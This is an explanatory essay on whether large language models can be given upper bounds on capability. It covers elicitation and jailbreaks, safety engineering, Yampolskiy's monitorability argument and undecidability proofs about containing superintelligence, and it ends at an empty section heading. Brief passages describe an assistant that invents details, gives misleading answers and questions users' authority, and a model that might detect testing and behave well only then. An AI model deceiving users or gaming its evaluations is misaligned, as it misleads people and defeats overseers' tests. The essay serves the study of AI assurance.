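# Whether the generality of large language models makes it impossible to bound what they can do

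## What it means to bound a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers call them general-purpose models because training on broad data lets people use the same network for many tasks its developer never specified, such as translating a letter, debugging code or explaining a tax form. Some of the possible tasks are harmful. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. They lacked an upper bound, which is a justified claim that a model cannot do more than a stated amount. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can have such a bound for a program this general, partly because the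 word "bound" covers several different claims.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe the steps in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A small program splits the user's prompt into tokens. The network takes in these tokens and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over the whole vocabulary. The setting T, called the temperature, controls how random the choice is. The software then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random using these probabilities.

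After this single step, the software adds the new token to the end of the list and runs the network again on the longer list, repeating until the output is complete. The context window is the largest number of tokens the network can take in at once.

Suppose the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, a realistic round figure. There are then 10⁵ prompts of one token, 10¹⁰ prompts of two, and (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph. A laboratory that ran a billion prompts a second for a century would test roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰ are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain. Current context windows also hold far more than 100 tokens. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic called this property open-endedness, meaning that the model accepts arbitrary inputs and can return arbitrary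 outputs, with no fixed list of uses.

The number of possible inputs rules out testing them all, but it does not by itself rule out a bound. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, yet chip designers can prove it correct without testing each one, because they know its structure and can specify addition exactly. Nobody has either advantage with a large language model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that formal methods can verify small neural networks but not networks of this scale, and that nobody has a formal specification for these larger networks.

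### The model and the system

People almost always use a language model as part of a larger system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found the line between "model" and "system" badly blurred, and they propose a workable distinction. The model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) together with the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. The system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world, any other components, and the configuration that connects them. The standing instructions that a company places before every conversation are therefore outside the model, as are the temperature setting and any database from which the software fetches documents. Filters that screen inputs or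 outputs are a borderline case, since some contain trained parameters of their own. Harding and Sharadin define the model more narrowly and treat even the sampling rule and the program that splits text into tokens as background conditions.

The division between model and system matters for bounds because a limit on the system may not hold for the model alone. A filter that blocks instructions for making explosives may support a limit on what the system does, but if someone copies the weights to a machine without the filter, that limit is gone, although the model is the same. Sun and colleagues describe a similar legal case. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to the system, but the data may well have stayed embedded in the model.

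### Three things a bound can limit

Take as the harm, X, a break-in at a company's payroll server. Someone who wants assurance that a language model will not lead to X could mean any of these:

- A limit on capability: no input, in any set-up, makes the model produce a program that would break into the server.
- A limit on behaviour: in a stated use, say answering shoppers' questions, the model produces such a program at most at a rate p, perhaps once in a million conversations.
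- A limit on effect: the system that contains the model cannot cause the break-in. Perhaps the machine has no network connection, and the software discards every output except a number from 1 to 5.

A capability limit would imply a behaviour limit with p = 0. A behaviour limit does not imply a capability limit, because a model that has never given shoppers an attack program may still give one to a skilled attacker who words the request differently. An effect limit can hold even if the model could easily write the attack program, but a capability limit does not guarantee an effect limit. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Even if a model cannot create malware (malicious software), inexperienced programmers might be able to create it by using the model and supplying what the model lacks.

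People also support these limits in different ways, which provide different levels of assurance. A proof derives the limit from stated assumptions and covers every case that meets them. A statistical estimate relies on a sample. If 10,000 conversations picked at random from real use contain no instance of X, then the rate p of X is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a figure that comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. The estimate applies to further conversations of the same kind, but not to conversations with an attacker, who does not pick prompts at random. An argued judgement is less rigorous than either a proof or an estimate. A person weighs test results, comparisons with other models and expert opinion, and concludes that X is acceptably unlikely. People can describe the result of any of these methods as "the model cannot do X", which is one reason why people who agree on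 the evidence still disagree about whether a bound exists.

### What "cannot" commits one to

The capability limit is the most ambitious of the claims, and it helps to write it out. Let x stand for an input and s for a set-up: the sampling rule, the tools, the number of attempts and so on. The claim is then

for every x and every s, not X(x, s).

One pair of input and set-up that yields X refutes the claim that a model cannot do X. Ten thousand pairs that don't yield X leave the claim open, because an untested pair still might. With 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts untested, passed tests can establish the claim only if some further argument connects the tested cases to the rest.

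Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure. A model that does X in a test can do at least X, which sets a lower bound. A failure establishes much less, because a different input or set-up might have worked. Harding and Sharadin collect cases in which researchers raised the performance of an unchanged network by putting worked examples in the prompt, having the model reason step by step, sampling differently, or even splitting the text into tokens another way. "Jailbreak" prompts, which get a model to answer requests that it normally refuses, are another example. Researchers call the search for inputs and set-ups that work "elicitation". Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, accept that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples)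 often reveal a capability but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

Read literally, though, the claim is too strong to be useful. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so if the software samples from the full vocabulary, any text has some chance of appearing. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. It could print a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits in its output. But with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the chance of any particular 100-token text is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and nobody would credit UNIFORM with mathematical ability. A model can also give a correct answer by copying it from the user. In one of their examples, the user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34.

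To claim seriously that a model cannot do X is therefore to claim that, for every s and every prompt x that does not already contain the answer, the probability of X is below some small ε. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks in a similar way. A task is out of the model's reach if the probability of a correct solution is negligible, feasible if that probability exceeds zero by a fixed margin, and on the unstable frontier if it falls in between. How small ε must be depends on how often someone can try. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a user who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. This gives a working capability to any user who can recognise a success on sight. Harding and Sharadin likewise accept that, for some harmful outputs such as hate speech, a single situation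 in which the model produces them may be cause for concern.

The phrase "every set-up" also needs a limit. If it includes unlimited further training, the claim is about what the weights could become, and hardly any large network would satisfy it. At the other extreme, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition makes capability measurable and is sensible for comparing two models. But a finding that a model cannot do something then holds only under that protocol, and a person who wants to misuse the model has good reason to change the protocol.

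### The choice of domain

Anwar and colleagues offer a compact notation for capability claims. Let f be the model, g a function that performs some task correctly, and A a set of inputs. Then

f|A ≈ g

means that f, restricted to the inputs in A, approximates g; in words, the model has capability g over domain A. If g is addition, which is defined for all real numbers, A might be the integers.

The choice of A matters most in this formula. There are 90 positive two-digit numbers, so there are 8,100 ordered pairs to add. If the question always has the same wording and the software always picks the most likely token, a tester can check every answer in that domain without statistics. If A contains every sum of whole numbers that fits in the context window, the tester can only check a sample. If A contains every way a person might pose a sum, in any language or in the middle of a story, nobody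 can list its members. A model that adds all 8,100 pairs correctly might still do poorly on sums posed within stories.

Anwar and colleagues cite a counting task on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was much less accurate when the right answer was a number that appears less often in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. They also note that research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs, depending on the examples each group chose.

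The same researchers want rigorous versions of three claims: that a capability is robustly present in a model, partly present, or completely absent. In their notation, robust presence requires the approximation to hold over all the relevant inputs, while partial presence requires it only over some part of them. Complete absence is harder to show because it means ruling out every part on which the model might succeed, including parts that no tester thought of. Someone can narrow the set of inputs until it is true that the model can do a task, but can't use the same method to show that the model is unable to do it.

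Engineers of safety-critical machines avoid the difficulty by fixing A in advance. They define an operational design domain, which states the conditions in which the makers intend a system to work and argue that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. It uses a simple sensor such as radar, and its control laws come from a model of how vehicles move. They argue that strong assurance is feasible for a domain as small as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

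Basic physics shows why such a short description is enough. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 91 metres to stop from 80 mph, and less from any lower speed. An engineer who bounds the stopping distance at the top speed on the worst permitted road surface has therefore bounded it for the infinitely many cases with lower speeds or better surfaces. The assurance is still narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such a brake can trigger unnecessarily, can cause a rear-end collision, and does nothing about hazards outside its domain.

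The same document is harder to write for a chatbot. The developer can put "customer service questions only" in the terms of use, but users can still type a request for malware or hide one in a poem. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers of general-purpose models do not know the contexts in which people will deploy them and so cannot anticipate the specific hazards. Prompts also can't be ordered on a scale like speed, where a tester could check the worst case to cover all the others, and changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer.

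So the method that works for the brake, stating the domain and then arguing for safety within it, has no obvious starting point for a model that accepts any text. This is plainly a problem for a capability limit, which has to hold for every prompt. It is less clearly a problem for a behaviour limit in one stated use, or for an effect limit on a system whose outputs pass through a narrow channel. Which of these bounds, if any, does generality rule out?

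## The argument that an open-ended model cannot be bounded

The most sweeping answer is that generality rules out any upper bound on what a model can do. Researchers have argued for this, or for something close to it, in two ways. Some argue that people find out what a model can do by trying inputs, and there are always more inputs to try. Others argue that engineers show a machine is safe by checking it against a description of its job, and a general-purpose model has no such description.

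### Abilities that appear only when someone asks

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) calls language models open-ended because people can ask them about any subject, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply an input that draws it out. The paper accepts that a model's average performance improves predictably as developers make it larger, but argues that nobody can predict its specific capabilities. It adds that even after training, a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities. The paper gives no measurement to support "most", and it is hard to see how anyone could make one, since counting the unknown capabilities would require a complete list of what the model can do, which nobody has.

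The first example is AI Dungeon, a text game in which players type what their characters do and a model continues the story. The game's developers had fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, so a product apparently made for one purpose in effect gave them access to the full range of GPT-3. The example shows that a developer's intention does not restrict what users type, and that fine-tuning for one use can leave other abilities in place. It is weaker evidence that models have abilities nobody knows about, because OpenAI's other customers were already using GPT-3 for many of the same things.

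An experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing an unknown ability. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict if a person under arrest would go on to commit another crime. Developers do not build language models for this task, and Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use one for it. They used a dataset on more than 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and took the wording of their prompts from an earlier experiment on human volunteers. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The model also showed a similar racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at 1.92 times the rate for white defendants. For the largest model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it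 included race.

So a model that developers trained for other purposes can have a harmful ability that nobody has noticed. But the researchers found this one as soon as they tested for it. They specified a task and measured the model's performance using an existing set of prompts. The resulting score is only a lower bound, since better prompts or further training might have raised it.

Open-ended outputs are hard to predict even when the input stays the same. Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems, with some of the details invented, and when they asked whether the examples were correct, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority. Few people would have predicted that from the prompt. But being unable to predict a reply doesn't mean that the range of possible replies is unknown, just as the roll of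 an ordinary die is unpredictable but always between one and six.

People who test a language model do not know everything it can do. In *Unexpected capabilities*, an article for policymakers, the Centre for Future Generations compares them to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs are hidden. For example, two researchers found that ChatGPT defined the word "distribute" when asked to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp".

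Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2022 paper, has said that developers can discover some of a model's abilities only after deploying it to a million people. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that models are "very unpredictable" and that developers grow them more than they build them.

### A machine without a stated job

Safety engineers have a different complaint, based on how their field assesses risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, describes the usual procedure. Engineers identify the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, multiply the probability of each by its severity to get a risk index, and decide how much risk is tolerable. Where the risk is too high, they add a safety function and set a limit on how often it may fail when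 needed.

Each of these steps requires a known use. Suppose a model answers patients' questions about medicines. One hazard is a wrong dose, and an engineer can estimate how often patients will ask about dangerous drugs and what an overdose would do to them. If the same model writes film reviews, that hazard nearly disappears and others, such as libel, replace it. Without a stated use, the engineer has no probabilities or severities to multiply. Khlaaf concludes that the lack of an operational design domain has made the risks of general-purpose models "intractable" to evaluate, because the models have so many applications.

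Khlaaf describes two further difficulties, which come from machine learning itself. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical part fails at random, but software fails because of its design, and nobody can yet quantify the novel and variable failures of a learned model as they can for an industrial control system. Formal verification would not be enough even if it could handle networks of this size, because a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and no standard procedure exists for assessing a "generic" vehicle in all domains.

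A metal rod is a simpler example of what these engineers want. The maker states what load the rod will bear, for how long, at what temperatures, and how much it may bend. A tester can then apply that load and check whether the rod stays within the limit. Without a stated load or bending limit, the tester can still hang weights from the rod, but no result will count as a pass or a failure. People who call a language model "safe" after testing it are in the same position if they never said what result would count as unsafe.

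The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's. In the abstract of their 2024 article in *First Monday*, they argue that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety.

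"Undefined" could describe either the term AGI or the system's applications. People disagree about the term. Globaia's website lists four rival definitions, including OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, calls its meaning "elusive and contested". This complaint does not apply to an existing language model, because its weights are a definite file that people can copy and test. But Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the article of the same title, applies "undefined" to the system's applications. In that sense, the word fits today's general-purpose models as well as AGI.

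Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that people can test narrow, deterministic systems because they know the edge cases (inputs at the limit of what a system should handle) and what a right answer looks like. "For general systems, you have infinite test surface, you have no edge cases," he said, adding that testers cannot even know what to test for. He said of GPT-4, "We cannot rule out bugs and capabilities because we haven't found them." He argues the point at more length in *On monitorability of AI* (2024), where he quotes Ganguli and colleagues' claims about unknown capabilities and acknowledges that narrow AI may be easier to monitor.

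### The argument in six steps

Put together, the two versions give this argument:

1. A general-purpose model accepts any text, and testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.
2. Some capabilities appear only with particular inputs, so the untested inputs may bring out capabilities that nobody has seen.
3. Therefore nobody can draw up a complete list of the model's capabilities.
4. Engineers show that a machine is safe by checking it against a specification in a stated domain of use, and a general-purpose model has neither.
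5. Without a complete list, or a specification and a domain, nobody can show that the model lacks any particular harmful capability.
6. Therefore nobody can give an upper bound on what the model can do.

No single author asserts all six steps. Ganguli and colleagues stop at step 3, and Khlaaf argues only for something like step 4. Yampolskiy comes closest to the conclusion. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a test can reveal a dangerous disposition but that nobody can develop a test that rules one out.

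**Untested inputs.** Step 1 is true, but as with the circuit that adds two numbers, it does not by itself rule out a bound. Even a network that nobody fully understands can have one if its outputs are narrow. Suppose a neural network takes a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels and names one of ten dog breeds. With 256 shades for each pixel, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible photographs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸², far more than the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. The network will misname some dogs, but it will never write malware, because it can only output one of ten labels. A language model is harder to bound mainly because its outputs are much less restricted.

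A program can accept any text and return any text and still be predictable. If it prints its input backwards, for example, its programmer knows what it will do in every case. Ganguli and colleagues concede that models with open-ended inputs and outputs have existed for decades, and say that the level of capability and the breadth are new. For the argument to work, then, the model must also be capable, and nobody can understand its inner workings well enough to say what it will do.

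**Hidden capabilities.** There is good evidence for step 2, including the recidivism experiment, the jailbreaks and the many cases in which researchers raised a model's performance by changing the prompt. It is less certain how large a hidden capability can be. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman doubted that a model could have hidden capabilities orders of magnitude greater than the ones people can see. Yampolskiy answered that you could talk to a savant without realising that they can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head, because you have to know to ask. His example shows that ordinary conversation can fail to reveal a remarkable ability, although anyone who thinks to ask about multiplication can discover this one in a few minutes.

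Inferring a model's hidden abilities from its visible ones is also risky. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's university website, proposes that AI abilities do not lie along a single scale. On that view, excellent performance on one type of task is no basis for assuming broad abilities, and failure on a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. If so, a tester who sees a model fail at an easy task should be cautious about concluding that it would fail at a hard one.

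Step 3 is true partly because nobody has a standard way of counting capabilities, which a complete list would require. Adding two-digit numbers could be one entry or 8,100, one for each problem. We would not need the list if we had a short description of how the model works that covered every case, but nobody has one.

Yampolskiy gives a more formal version of this step. He defines the monitorability of a system A as a mapping

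M(A): I → P(U)

where I is the set of inputs, U is the set of potential advanced capabilities, and P(U) is the set of all combinations of those capabilities. Monitorability is high only if an observer can predict accurately and confidently, for every input, which combination will appear. With 30 capabilities there are 2³⁰ combinations, over a billion, so it is easy to believe that nobody will meet this standard. A bound on one capability requires much less. The observer needs a yes or a no about that capability and can ignore the other 29. That answer still has to hold for every input, which is hard enough, but the billion combinations are no longer part of the problem.

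Yampolskiy also writes that emergent properties, meaning abilities that nobody programmed in, cannot be "pre-detected" by definition. This is true of anything that fits a definition ruling out detection in advance, but it doesn't establish whether a particular ability, such as writing malware, fits that definition.

**The missing specification.** Step 4 is right that nobody has a full specification of what a general-purpose model should do, but a specification can be partial. "Never produces a working program that breaks into the payroll server" forbids one result and doesn't restrict anything else, and a tester who finds such a program knows that the model has failed. Similarly, the rod's maker usually doesn't know whether a customer will put it in a car or a bookshelf, but rates it anyway. The rod would be just as strong without the rating, because a missing standard limits what people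 are entitled to claim about an object but doesn't change the object.

A rod that holds 500 kilograms will also hold 400, so testing it at the heaviest load covers the lighter ones. An emergency brake can be tested at its worst case in the same way, but no worst-case prompt covers all the others. People can therefore easily write a partial specification for a model, but they have no comparable way to check it.

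Khlaaf does not draw the conclusion in step 6. She calls it "unproductive" to presume that someone must first evaluate general-purpose models for all conceivable tasks, and asks instead for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She finds it intractable to assess the model in general, but this does not rule out a limit on what it does in one application.

### From an incomplete list to no limit

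Most of the trouble is in step 5. The steps before it support a claim about at least one capability:

there is some capability c that the model has and nobody has found.

The conclusion needs a claim about all of them:

for every capability c that the model lacks, nobody can show that it lacks c.

Even if no one can list everything a model can do, it does not follow that no one can rule out a particular ability. A biologist who surveys a forest will never list all of its beetles, and may find a new species every year. She can still report that there are no elephants, because elephants leave dung, tracks and broken trees that a survey would almost certainly have found. Her confidence depends on how likely she was to miss an elephant, not on how complete her list of beetles is.

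Probability theory gives the same answer for a model. Let q be the probability, before any testing, that the model has capability c. Let m be the probability that the tests would miss c if the model had it. If the tests find nothing, and if they never give a false alarm, the probability that the model has c becomes

qm / (qm + 1 − q).

Suppose that, before testing, the probability that a model has a particular capability is 20%. If the tests would miss the capability one time in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If they would miss it nine times in ten, the probability falls only to about 18%. The calculation does not depend on how many other capabilities the model may have.

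The closest reply to the argument is that a bound on one named harm does not need a full list of abilities. This is sound, but a harm like the break-in at the payroll server can come about in many ways, and anyone who wants to rule it out must think of them all or find a step they share. The list of ways is far shorter than a list of everything the model can do, but it may also be incomplete. The value of m is uncertain too. Biologists know from long experience how visible elephants are, but nobody has comparable experience of how reliably a set of prompts will expose a new model's skill at hacking. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a system might detect that people are testing it and behave well for that reason. In that case m could be close to 1, and a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model lacks the skill.

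The reply doesn't address harms that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore still supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody can now certify that a general-purpose model has no harmful capability of any kind. In a passage quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, the UK government's AI Safety Institute similarly said that it would not designate any AI system as "safe". A person can accept this conclusion and still defend a bound on how much a model can help with one particular weapon.

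Step 5 also depends on the standard of proof. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that formal verification might provide 99.9% assurance, and more with more resources, but never 100%. He gave the example of a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. To expect fewer than one failure, a developer would need a failure rate below roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per decision, which no practical amount of testing could establish.

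In the interview he explained that he sets the standard so high because humanity would get no second chance with a superintelligence, while the victim of a hack can get a new credit card. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had already distinguished general AI from narrow AI in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), where they rated the failures of narrow AI as moderately serious, like those in cybersecurity. This is a good argument for demanding more evidence as the possible harm grows. But a limit with a small remaining probability of error is still a limit, and the argument does not show that a shop must meet the same standard before it lets a chatbot answer questions about refunds.

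### People, programming languages and computers

People set limits on open-ended things all the time, which would be impossible if step 5 were right as it stands. An employee can understand an unlimited range of sentences and reply with anything, and no employer has a list of everything an applicant can do. Employers nevertheless rely on examinations, references and supervision. A bank that requires two signatures for a large transfer limits how much one dishonest clerk can steal, even if the bank knows nothing about the clerk's talents.

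The two-signature rule works quite well for language models because it limits effects, whatever the model's ability, but judgements of ability transfer badly from people to models. An interviewer knows from long experience of other people that an applicant who struggles with fractions is probably not a brilliant engineer. Such inferences are much weaker for AI systems if they have the uneven profile that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* suggests. Models also differ from clerks in scale, since a company can run thousands of copies at once, and a prompt that defeats one will probably defeat the others. Even for people, the bounds are loose. Yampolskiy observes that lie detector tests have not stopped employees from betraying their employers.

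A programming language such as Python is open-ended in a stricter sense, since people can write an unlimited number of programs in it. Administrators who have to run a stranger's program can limit it without listing every possible program. They deny it access to the network or to certain files, and that limit holds for every program, provided the software enforcing it has no flaw. An administrator can restrict a language model in the same way.

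But a programming language has two advantages over a model. Its documentation states what each instruction does, so a careful reader can often work out what a program will do before running it. The language also supplies no expertise. A person who does not know how to break into a server will not learn how from Python, whereas a language model may provide the knowledge along with the code. Network restrictions do not solve this problem if the person can read the model's answer and act on it elsewhere.

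General-purpose computers come nearest to having a true upper bound on capability. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, including programs not yet written. But if it performs 10¹⁰ operations a second, a task that needs 10²⁰ operations will take about 300 years, whatever program it runs. A single measurement of speed is therefore enough to rule out many tasks, without a list of the programs the laptop could run.

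A language model has limits of this kind too. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and its context window limits how much text it can take in. These limits apply whatever the prompt is, so an open-ended model can be bounded in some ways. But they do little to rule out the harms that people worry about, because a dangerous set of instructions may fit on a page and take very little computation to print. Bounding what the page contains would require reasoning about what the program does as well as the resources it uses. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can answer such questions for every possible program, and some researchers believe those proofs show that language models can't be bounded in this way.

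## What mathematical proofs show about limits

The oldest of these proofs is Alan Turing's from 1936. He proved that no program can examine every other program, together with its input, and correctly report whether it would eventually stop or run forever. Determining this is called the halting problem. Suppose someone had a checker that could solve it. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping forever if the prediction is "stops". The checker is wrong about this program, so it doesn't work for every program. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly in every case.

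No general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If his theorem applies to language models, it may be impossible to determine whether a model would ever write a program that breaks into a payroll server.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

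*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such properties, including whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever acts outside a permitted set. Whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines is not such a property, because it concerns the code, and anyone can check it by counting.

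The proof shows that anyone who could decide P could also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker C decides P, and suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Choose some program G that has P. Then, for any program T and input I, write a new program N that does two things:

1. It runs T on I and throws away the result.
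2. It runs G on whatever input the user gave to N.

If T halts on I, N reaches the second step and behaves like G, so N has P. If T never halts on I, N never gets past the first step and gives no output, so N lacks P. C's answer about N would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. Turing proved that no program can decide this for every program and input, so C cannot exist.

Melo and colleagues also state the proof in terms of AI. Suppose a verifier could tell, for every model, whether it always behaves acceptably. Someone could then build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code and gives an unacceptable output exactly when the verifier approves.

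### The case that nobody can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same kind of proof to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. The proof starts with a hypothetical function Harm(R, D) that reports whether running program R on input D will harm people. To contain the machine, its operators would block R whenever the answer is yes. But for any program T and input I, someone could write a program that first runs T on I and then carries out an explicitly harmful act. This program causes harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

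Alfonseca and colleagues state the two assumptions needed to extend this argument to superintelligence. The machine must be able to run any program, as can a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Its language must also include at least one act that harms people.

Melo and colleagues list Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and his work on monitoring among the earlier papers that call some question about AI undecidable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines Turing's result with a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. That conclusion is too strong, because undecidability means that no method works for every program, and many individual programs are predictable.

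Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of the difference. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine is one, and when they wrote, nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 machines with only five states stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge used a computer-checked proof to settle the question for all five-state machines, though the general question is still undecidable. A developer who wants a bound likewise needs an answer about one file of weights, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such an answer.

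Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that opening a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They think it is not obvious that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence. This worry is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem, which applies equally to phone apps.

### A fixed context window makes a model finite

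A language model also lacks the unlimited memory of Turing's idealised computer. If the software always picks the most likely token and stops after a set number of tokens, the model's behaviour could be written as a table with one entry for each prompt that fits in the context window. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) describes such a model as equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

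Questions about the outputs of a model that always halts and takes inputs of limited length are decidable. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input is L bits long, a tester could run all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. This procedure always ends with the right answer, but nobody could carry it out, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has no general shortcut, because any untried prompt could be the one that produces a bad output.

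Someone who can also inspect the weights might do better, though probably not in every case. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking a model's safety on all inputs is coNP-complete, even if the standard allows some error. For problems of this kind, anyone can quickly confirm that an input is bad once they have it, but nobody knows a fast general method for proving that there are no bad inputs. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. Yao's claim is again about the hardest cases, and a particular network might be easier to check.

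A guarantee that a system halts makes its other properties decidable only if its input also has a maximum length, which a context window provides. Melo and colleagues write that the guarantee alone is enough. But consider a program that accepts any whole number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and prints "harm" if T has stopped by then and "safe" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it prints "harm" for some n if and only if T halts, so no general method can check whether programs of this type ever print "harm".

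### A model in a loop can run any program

People often run a model repeatedly. In an AI agent, software passes the model's output to tools or a memory, adds the results to the next prompt, and runs the model again. Schuurmans showed that such a loop can restore the full power of a universal Turing machine.

Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory that held named values. In each cycle, the software fetched a prompt from the memory and ran the model on it. Simple pattern matching then turned the output into changes to the memory, including which prompt to fetch next. The prompts described the rules of U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each rule specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, given its current state and the symbol it reads. Schuurmans tested all 29 cases, and the model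 gave the right output each time. With unlimited memory, the whole system could therefore run any program.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini replaced the external memory with the model's own output. The software adds each output to the end of a growing text, and the context window moves along that text. They wrote a single prompt that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly apply all 2,027 rules of another universal system.

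Turing's result applies to these systems if nothing limits their memory or output. No method can tell, for every possible starting text, whether such a system will eventually print a given word. But the earlier capability question, whether any input makes the system output X, is easy to answer for a universal machine. The answer is always yes, because the user can supply a program that prints X, as they could on a laptop. This shows that the model can follow simple rules reliably, but it is not evidence that the model contains the knowledge needed to break into a server.

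In his experiment, Schuurmans also established exactly what a large language model does within a very small domain. He did not understand the model's overall behaviour, but he could test every prompt the machine would ever use. The result was still fragile, since some other models failed and he couldn't get Flan-U-PaLM to follow if-then-else instructions reliably.

Real memory is finite, and software can stop a loop after a fixed number of cycles. Either limit makes the system's properties decidable in principle again. Melo and colleagues add that the limit should be small enough to be useful. They contrast 2⁸⁰ cases, which they regard as tractable, with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of a one-million-bit memory.

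### Building a program around a proof

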